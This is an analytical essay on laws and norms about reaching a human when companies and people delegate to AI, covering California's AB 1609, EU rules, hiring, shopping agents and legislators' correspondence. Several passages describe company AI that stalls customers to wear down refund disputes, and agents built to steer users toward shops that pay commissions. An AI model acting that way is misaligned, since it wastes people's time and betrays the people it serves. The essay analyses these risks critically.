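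The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes a survey of 594 consumers in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI immediately. But only 16% of that group, about 13% of everyone surveyed, would wait 11 minutes or more. So a company that makes customers wait the full 15 minutes would comply with the Act but lose most of the people who wanted a person. The callback is probably more useful to them, because they can do something else while they wait.

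CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, wrote for a coalition of business groups that the June draft would be expensive to comply with and could worsen service and raise prices. In the committee's analysis, Internet Works, an industry group, argued more specifically that imposing a duty on companies that offer a chatbot would discourage them from offering helpful ones, that secure online tools can check someone's identity more safely than a phone call, and that time limits would push staff to finish calls quickly instead of solving problems.

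The worry about time limits is the most serious, since the Act measures how quickly a person answers but not whether that person helps. The objection about phone calls is weaker against the final text, which lets an online company provide a human by chat. A badly designed rule could also lose the advantages of chatbots. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) says they handle routine questions quickly, cheaply and at any hour, though it also describes the "chatbot purgatory" in which customers get stuck.

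*California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, criticised an earlier draft that gave companies only five minutes to find a person. The foundation thought the limits were too rigid and that gaps in enforcement would undermine the bill's goals. Legislators later raised the limit to 15 minutes, added the callback and accepted any "commercially reasonable and practicable" system designed to comply as proof of good faith.

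These changes made the Act more workable but weaker. An early draft would have required companies to run a complaints process for customers who couldn't reach a person, but the final text does not. A customer whom the AI won't transfer has to rely on a prosecutor to act, so she cannot use her right to reach a person while she is stuck.

### European rights to human intervention

Directive (EU) 2023/2673 has applied since June 2026 to financial services that consumers buy at a distance, such as online or by phone. Sellers must explain a proposed contract well enough for the consumer to judge whether it suits her needs and finances. If the seller uses online tools such as chatbots to explain it, she has the right to get human intervention on request before she signs and, in justified cases, afterwards. The person who intervenes must use the same language as the pre-contract information.

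The Directive sets no time limit like California's, but it applies to small sellers as well as large ones. The human's role under the Directive is to help the consumer understand what she is agreeing to. A borrower who has fallen behind might have a justified case if she needs someone to explain what will happen to her loan, but her right is less certain than that of someone who has not yet signed. The Directive is a fallback, and EU laws on particular products, such as consumer loans, can apply their own rules instead.

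Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Regulation's introductory text lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human involvement as examples.

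Three exceptions allow an organisation to use a fully automated decision: if it needs one to enter into or carry out a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the first and third, the person can still obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision, so her right to have a human decide becomes a right to human review. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must itself contain suitable safeguards.

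Article 22 covers only decisions based *solely* on automation, so its value depends on how much a human must do for a decision to fall outside it. European data protection authorities have advised that the person must have the authority and competence to change the result, and that token involvement doesn't count. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed a loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan.

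PSG's hiring process would probably fall outside Article 22 even in Europe, because recruiters reviewed the interviews and made the decisions. The article would therefore give applicants no right to a human interviewer, even though they spoke only to an AI. The Directive could give a customer a human to talk to, but no say over who decides. It does not cover job applicants, so European law protects them only from some decisions made by AI.

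### Would people be better off with a good machine?

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, which is mainly about decisions by the state, the law professor Aziz Huq argues that a general right to a human decision would be a mistake. He finds that none of four possible justifications supports such a right: that humans might be more accurate across the population, that people might have an interest in taking part in decisions about them and getting reasons, that the state might owe everyone an individual and reasoned decision, and that machine decisions might harm people other than those they concern.

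He proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Where a task suits machine prediction, he thinks worries about due process, privacy and discrimination usually call for better systems, not human replacements. Requiring an institution to repair its software helps everyone the software assesses, whereas offering human decisions on request helps only the people who ask, if it helps them at all.

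The assessment results in Avery and colleagues' experiment give Huq some support. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool both scored the recorded interviews. The AI, an older kind of language model that read only the transcripts, was generally at least twice as good as the recruiters at predicting how applicants' careers had gone a year later. The recruiters let the first answer influence their view of the rest, and their scores varied with the time of day, so an applicant who insisted on a human assessor might have been scored by someone who was tired. The AI also gave higher scores than recruiters did to women and to Black and Hispanic applicants, and a shortlist based on its scores would have included over 10 percentage points more women.

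However, the researchers measured success by whether applicants had found a new job or held a senior one, not by how well they worked. More than half of American firms use AI in recruiting, according to estimates in the paper, so the AI may partly have predicted which applicants other employers' software would rate highly.

One reply to Huq is that calibration concerns groups. A system may be right about 90% of similar borrowers but lack information about a loan from one borrower's sister that makes her case different. Even if the system is well calibrated, she still needs a way to tell someone about that loan. Huq could answer that human reviewers also make mistakes, and that adding them may do more harm than good.

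Whether human review reduces mistakes depends on who asks for it. Suppose a share *w* of appeals concern wrong decisions, and reviewers correct a wrong decision with probability *c* but wrongly overturn a right one with probability *d*. Review reduces mistakes only if *wc* > (1 − *w*)*d*. If reviewers correct 60% of wrong decisions and overturn 10% of right ones, 100 appeals that include 20 wrong decisions will lead to 12 corrections and 8 new mistakes. If only 10 of the decisions are wrong, there will be 6 corrections and 9 new mistakes.

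As an AI improves, fewer of its decisions are wrong, so review becomes less useful unless the people who appeal have good reason to. They often do, because an applicant knows if the AI misheard the name of her last employer, and a borrower knows if it didn't count a payment. A right of review is therefore most valuable when people can see the facts the AI relied on and point to a mistake, and when the reviewer needs a reason to overturn a decision. This supports combining Huq's right with a right of review.

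Another reply is that hardly anyone can tell whether a decision about them was well calibrated. To find out, they would need data on thousands of other people and probably a lawyer. They can, however, tell immediately whether they have reached a human. Auditors or regulators would therefore have to enforce a right to a well-calibrated decision, and until they exist, asking for a person may be the only protection people can use without help.

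Huq's argument also doesn't apply to every right to a human. A customer who complains that a chatbot can't understand her question hasn't received a decision. Huq's doubts about human judgement are a reason not to make humans decide more cases, but they don't justify leaving customers without anyone to talk to. The narrower recognition argument about life sentences and similar decisions isn't about accuracy, so greater accuracy doesn't answer it.

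### Whether a human with a script is enough

AB 1609 defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides customer service or support for the company, but it doesn't require that person to have any authority. A call centre agent who can only read answers off a screen would meet the definition, even if an AI had just written those answers. A customer could therefore leave the AI, wait 14 minutes for a person, and get the same answer.

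Such an agent might still do some good by noticing that a caller is confused or frightened, or by recognising a problem that doesn't fit any of the options on his screen. But if he can't act on what he notices or pass it to someone who can, the caller is no closer to a way out than she was with the AI.

An agent who could only repeat the website would arguably not satisfy the Directive, which gives the consumer a right to human intervention so that she can understand the contract. Under Article 22, the reviewer must be able to change the decision. Both rights therefore require more of the human than California's does, although an organisation could still give reviewers so many cases that they approve nearly everything.

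Asking for a person could even make a customer worse off. Suppose a lender lets its AI extend a loan by up to six months but lets its call-centre staff extend it by only one. A borrower who asks for a human could lose up to five months. The law could prevent this by requiring that the human can do at least whatever the AI can, and can refer unusual cases to someone with the power to decide them. It could then give companies more than 15 minutes to find that person, since most customers would rather wait for a callback from someone who can solve the problem than get a quick answer from someone who can't.

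## Reciprocity and power: which side may delegate

A right to reach a human doesn't limit how much a company may delegate to AI. Other rules could protect people by restricting who may delegate, or by requiring anyone who delegates to accept the same from the other side. The argument for these rules is that delegation can be unequal. For example, a company may take an hour of someone's time without spending any of its own, or an employer may use a tool on applicants while forbidding them to use it.

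### Who spends the time

Suppose a phone company charges a customer £40 for calls she says she never made. If she keeps disputing the charge, she has a 50% chance of getting the money back, so the dispute is worth £20 to her. If she values her time at £12 an hour, she should give up once she expects the dispute to take more than 100 minutes.

If the customer gives up, the company gains £20 on average, because it keeps the £40 for certain instead of having an even chance of losing it. But if an employee paid £15 an hour has to keep her talking for 100 minutes, the company spends £25 to gain £20, so it does better to check the bill quickly. With an AI that costs 60p an hour, the same 100 minutes cost £1, and stalling becomes profitable.

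A company that delegates its calls to AI can take up more of its customers' time without planning to. Employees' wages gave it a reason to keep calls short. With AI, long calls cost it almost nothing, so nobody there has much reason to shorten them.

Imbalance isn't wrong in itself, since wasting an employee's time too would not give the customer back her own. It matters more whether she spends longer with the AI than she would have with a person. Many of PSG's applicants, for example, probably saved time by not having to wait for a recruiter, even though the recruiters saved more.

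Individuals can impose the same burden on businesses. Someone who wants a cheap tent can have an AI phone 20 shops to ask the price. If each call takes two minutes, shop workers spend 40 minutes on a request that took ten seconds to type, and at least 19 of the shops make no sale. If she had made the calls herself, she would probably have stopped after three or four.

### AI for employers but not applicants

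Amazon has used AI to assess job applicants and has restricted applicants' use of it. In November 2022, the news site Recode reported on a leaked Amazon document about software called Automated Applicant Evaluation, which compared applicants' CVs with those of successful employees and could send promising applicants to an interview without a recruiter's involvement. In February 2025, Business Insider reported that Amazon had told its recruiters they could disqualify applicants who used generative AI in an interview without permission. The reports concern different stages of hiring, and Amazon may have changed its software between them.

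Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a looser double standard. In early 2025 it asked job applicants not to use AI assistants when applying, although it encouraged its employees to use them at work. It relaxed the rule that July. Applicants could still ask why the company didn't want them to use the tool it sells, even though this case does not involve AI screening.

An employer can defend different rules on AI use for interviewers and applicants, because the interview is meant to test only the applicant. If the job requires calming angry customers face to face, for example, the employer needs to know whether the applicant can do it without an AI's help.

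This defence covers only abilities that the job requires people to have unaided. It doesn't cover a letter about why someone wants to work for the company, particularly if only software will read and score it. In that case, nobody at the company hears the applicant's own reasons, even if the employer says it wants them and she spent an evening writing them down.

Employers also have a practical reason to ban AI from applications. If it takes an hour to write an application, someone with ten free hours can apply for ten jobs. If AI cuts that to a minute, she can apply for 600, and her application no longer shows that she is especially interested in the job. Employers who receive thousands of such applications will want AI to sort them, which gives applicants a further reason not to spend an hour on each. If employers ban AI only for applicants, applicants have to do all the extra work of preventing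 this. An employer could share that work by promising that a person will read anything it requires applicants to write unaided.

The penalties are unequal too. An employer may reject an applicant it suspects of using AI, even if the suspicion is wrong. But an employer that breaks a promise to have a person read applications will rarely get caught.

### Shops that refuse customers' agents

Businesses can also refuse to deal with AI. A shop worker can hang up on an AI caller, and an online shop can block a customer's AI agent. The most prominent dispute is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop through a customer's Amazon account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of disguising the assistant's activity as ordinary browsing.

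Amazon won a court order in March 2026 that kept Perplexity's assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order on 4 August (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a hacking law that applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Comet runs on the customer's own computer. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but the contact with Amazon comes from the customer's browser.

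According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the judges concluded that the assistant, "however advanced", is a tool and not a person, so the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court as saying that the ban on Perplexity would "impair consumer choice". On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

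The suit continues in the lower court. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies on contract law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The August ruling established only that Amazon was unlikely to keep Perplexity's agent out with hacking law. It left Amazon free to set terms of service for its site, so it did not establish that customers have a right to send an agent.

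Amazon blocked Meta's assistant, Muse. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from the assistant. Amazon objected that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, and that Muse appears to store customers' login details. Meta has said that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well.

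These objections differ in strength. A shop has good reason to refuse an agent that puts customers' passwords at risk. It can also reasonably expect agents to identify themselves, but that justifies blocking only those that don't. The complaint about personalisation is weaker, because a customer has no duty to look at what Amazon wants to show her. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the dispute as part of a larger fight over who will control the relationship with the customer.

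Amazon cannot make the shop worker's complaint about wasted time, since its website handles the order whether a person or an agent places it. It has already delegated its own side of the sale but wants customers to use the site themselves. Its Buy for Me feature also uses AI to buy from other companies' websites for Amazon's customers.

Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits an app that lists a restaurant's menu and leaves the restaurant to handle complaints about cold food. An agent that uses a customer's account to order what she asked for is more like a friend who shops for her. But unlike a friend, Meta's agent could serve millions of customers and decide which shops they see first. Amazon may have a fair claim to negotiate with Meta over that, though the customer who only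 wants her shopping done has no part in the negotiation.

### When a legislator's office delegates

A member of the US House of Representatives represents an average of 747,184 people, according to The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* (2023). Giving each constituent one minute a year would take more than 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. A legislator who does not delegate to AI will therefore usually delegate to staff or send a standard letter.

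The GovLab summarises an experiment by Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch on legislators using AI to answer constituents, published in 2023 and carried out when ChatGPT was still new. Participants saw several replies to a constituent's message and rated whether they could trust the legislator. A person wrote one reply with AI support, an AI drafted another under close human oversight, and an AI wrote a third by itself. For comparison, participants also saw either an ordinary human reply or a standard letter. Only some participants learned which replies AI had drafted.

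Every reply involving AI earned the legislator more trust than the standard letter did, especially those in which a person had taken part. As in the robot-court experiments, AI looks better when the alternative is a human procedure that gives people very little. The result does not show that constituents would prefer an AI's reply to one a person had thought about.

Later work is mixed. In Nie (2025), citizens and civil servants rated messages to each other higher for trust and politeness after an AI had modified them. But *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports penalties for campaigns that use AI to contact people, based on an experiment with 1,800 participants in each of two countries, the United States and Britain. The results may differ because constituents who write to a legislator want an answer, while voters contacted by a campaign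 didn't ask to hear from it.

More trust is not necessarily good. The GovLab notes that better replies may not lead legislators to absorb what constituents tell them. If a reply mentions a constituent's closed bus route but nobody in the office knows the route has closed, she trusts the legislator more because she wrongly believes the office listened. Neblo (2025), in testimony to Congress, recommended that AI support discussion between representatives and citizens, not replace it. An office could do that by having AI sort letters by problem and draft answers, while the legislator reads a sample and learns how many people have lost their bus.

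Constituents can delegate as well. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes an experiment in which more than 7,000 state legislators received emails written by either people or GPT-3, a language model that predates ChatGPT. Response rates differed by only about two percentage points. If AI writes the letters as well as the replies, legislators can no longer use the number of letters to judge how much people care about an issue.

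### Four possible rules

Four rules could decide who may delegate.

- **Parity:** a party that delegates must let the other party do so too.
- **Role:** people must fill some roles in person, so whoever holds such a role may not delegate it.
- **Stakes:** the law or a norm should limit delegation where the outcome is grave, for example by requiring a person to make the final decision.
- **The minimally viable permissibility principle:** a person's digital duplicate is permissible if it meets five conditions. There must be informed consent to its creation and continuing use, it must have at least some positive value, people who deal with it must know what it is, and someone must take appropriate steps to reduce the risks. There must also be no reason to think that the situation calls for the real person's presence.

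The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed the last of these in 2024, as a principle for digital duplicates. They define a digital duplicate as a partial copy of a real person that can act to some extent by itself, such as a chatbot that answers students in their professor's style. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* later applied the principle to Holocaust testimony. Most AI delegates don't copy anyone, so the principle has to be extended to cover them by replacing the copied person's consent with the delegator's.

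The table shows whether each rule would let the delegator use AI in the four cases.

| Rule | Employer's AI interviews an applicant | Lender's AI phones a late borrower | Customer's AI phones a small shop | Friend sends an AI-written apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Yes, if the applicant may use AI too | Yes, if the lender will deal with her AI | Yes, if the customer will deal with the shop's AI | Yes, if the friend would accept an AI-written reply |
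| Role | Yes, unless choosing staff is a role for people | Yes | Yes | No, because only the person who did wrong can apologise |
| Stakes | In part, with a person deciding | In part if she could lose her home, otherwise yes | Yes | Yes |
| Danaher and Nyholm, extended | Yes, with disclosure and safeguards | Yes, with disclosure and safeguards | Yes, if the AI says what it is | Not clearly, because the friend's own attention matters |

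Parity is the wrong rule when the two sides have different roles. An employer that uses an AI interviewer would have to let an applicant send an AI to answer the questions, and would learn nothing about whether she could do the job. It would also let a judge leave the decision on a life sentence to an AI as long as the defendant could have an AI defend him. And parity does little for a borrower who has no AI, or whose AI cannot get past the lender's security checks.

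The role rule works well for the apology unless the friend needs help making it. Someone who has lost most of her speech after a stroke may know exactly what she did wrong but need an AI to put it into sentences. A ban on delegation would stop her from apologising. The rule also needs a list of roles, and people will tend to list whatever roles humans happen to fill now. Most of PSG's applicants chose the AI interviewer, which they could not have done if interviewing had been on the list.

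The stakes rule would allow the AI-written apology, because it can't easily count the loss of a friend's goodwill as a grave outcome. If it did, it would cover nearly everything people care about. The rule can also harm the people it is meant to protect. The man who was ashamed of his gambling might be about to lose his house, and a strict limit would then make him explain himself to an employee.

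Danaher and Nyholm's principle requires consent from the person being duplicated, but not from the people who deal with the duplicate. Suppose a landlord has a clearly labelled duplicate of himself answer his tenants. It saves him hours a week, but getting something repaired takes each of his 50 tenants an extra ten minutes. The duplicate could satisfy the principle if the landlord's benefit outweighs the tenants' loss, even though they never agreed to the exchange. The principle also gives conditions that are sufficient for a duplicate to be permissible, without claiming that they are necessary, so on a strict reading it can't show that any duplicate is impermissible.

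Most of the hard cases depend on the condition about presence, which doesn't specify which situations call for the real person. Someone who sends a duplicate to chat with their spouse every evening clearly fails the condition. Whether a professor who sends one to a tutorial also fails it depends on what the students came for.

The rules work better when each is applied to the complaints it suits. Parity suits disputes in which both sides do much the same thing, such as the argument over the phone bill. A company that uses an AI on the phone has little ground for refusing to deal with the customer's. The role rule suits apologies, provided that it requires people to think for themselves, even if an AI does the typing. The stakes rule suits decisions about jobs and homes if the person affected can waive it. None of these rules protects the shop workers who answer 20 calls about a tent, because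 the customer would happily let the shops use AI, the stakes are low and no role requires her to phone in person. Protecting them would require a limit on how much of other people's time a delegator may use.

### Rules for manners and rules for courts

A law works best when outsiders can tell whether someone has broken it. A regulator can check whether a lender's phone line accepts calls from borrowers' agents, but no court could sensibly decide whether Anna thought about Ben before she pressed send. If she didn't, the worst consequence for her is that Ben thinks less of her, which is about the right penalty.

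Social norms also suit acts whose meaning is still changing, because a statute passed now would fix today's reaction in place. Many people would find it disrespectful to pay strangers to mourn at a parent's funeral, but the practice showed respect in ancient Rome and still does in Taiwan. People may come to see AI-drafted thank-you notes as normal, or they may value handwritten notes more.

The customer with the tent is another case for a norm. Her AI could ask one question, avoid busy hours and hang up at once if the worker objects. A law would have to define a busy hour and make exceptions for disabled callers, whereas a shop worker can use her judgement. The companies that supply the assistants can follow such a norm more easily than their users can, because they can build it into millions of calls. If they don't, shops will stop answering, and callers who depend on AI will lose most.

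People may not develop such norms on their own, because delegators think mainly about what delegation does for them. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks they might give to an AI agent. Participants were more willing to delegate communication and travel than tasks involving their health or work. They cared about trust, savings and whether they would miss doing the task themselves. Communication is also where someone else most often has to deal with the agent.

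Norms work poorly when one side can ignore the other's disapproval. Ben can stop returning Anna's calls, but a borrower who ignores her lender still owes the money, and an applicant who complains about a double standard may not get the job. Terms of service can't replace a law in such cases, because one side writes them. Amazon, for example, was enforcing a rule it alone had written when it told Muse's users that unauthorised agents break conditions to which its customers "have agreed".

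### When both sides send an AI

Letting both sides delegate removes the unequal burden. If the customer with the £40 charge has an AI that also costs 60p an hour, a 100-minute dispute costs her £1. The company can no longer wear her down, so it has no reason to stall.

A customer who uses an AI to seek a refund may still lose because the company has a better one. In a hypothetical case, the company's AI might cut her chance of a refund from 50% to 30%. Wheeler and colleagues cite experiments on negotiations between agents in which consumers who delegated to weaker models systematically lost money.

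| How the dispute is handled | Her chance of the £40 | Cost to her | What she gains on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| She talks to an employee for 20 minutes | 50% | £4 | £16 |
| She faces an AI that stalls, and gives up | 0% | At least her time so far | Nothing |
| Her weaker AI faces the company's AI | 30% | £1 | £11 |

On these figures, delegation on both sides removes most of the unfairness of one-sided delegation but introduces a smaller one. Sending her own AI is much better for her than facing the company's AI by herself, but worse than talking to an employee who deals with the bill promptly. Her AI would need to win about 43% of the time to be as good as talking to that employee.

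The remaining unfairness is harder to notice. A customer who spends 100 minutes on the phone knows the company has wasted her time. If her AI reports that it tried and failed, she can't tell whether the company was right about the bill or had the better software. She loses an average of £8 in refunds per dispute, which is too little to investigate, but the company saves £800,000 over 100,000 such disputes.

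Even without AI, a confident customer with a lawyer in the family does better in a dispute than one who struggles with English or hates confrontation. An AI assistant costs far less than a lawyer, so it could narrow the gap between customers even while the company keeps its advantage over all of them. Whether it does will depend partly on who can afford the best models.

An agent's loyalty may matter as much as its skill. Wheeler and colleagues suggest that the company supplying an agent may design it to serve the company's own commercial goals. A shopping assistant that earns a commission from some shops may bargain well and still send its user to the wrong shop. If large retailers can also block every outside agent, their customers may have to rely on an assistant that works for the retailer.

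When a dispute has a right answer, the two sides don't need equally skilled agents. The customer either made the disputed calls or didn't, and her AI's skill should not affect the outcome. Companies could give both agents the same call records and let an independent ombudsman settle whatever the agents cannot. That would not help with prices and wages, which have no correct figure for an ombudsman to find. If suppliers owed a duty of loyalty to the people their agents represent, and people had a right to bring an outside agent, they could at least choose who bargains for them, but those with weaker agents would still tend to get worse deals.
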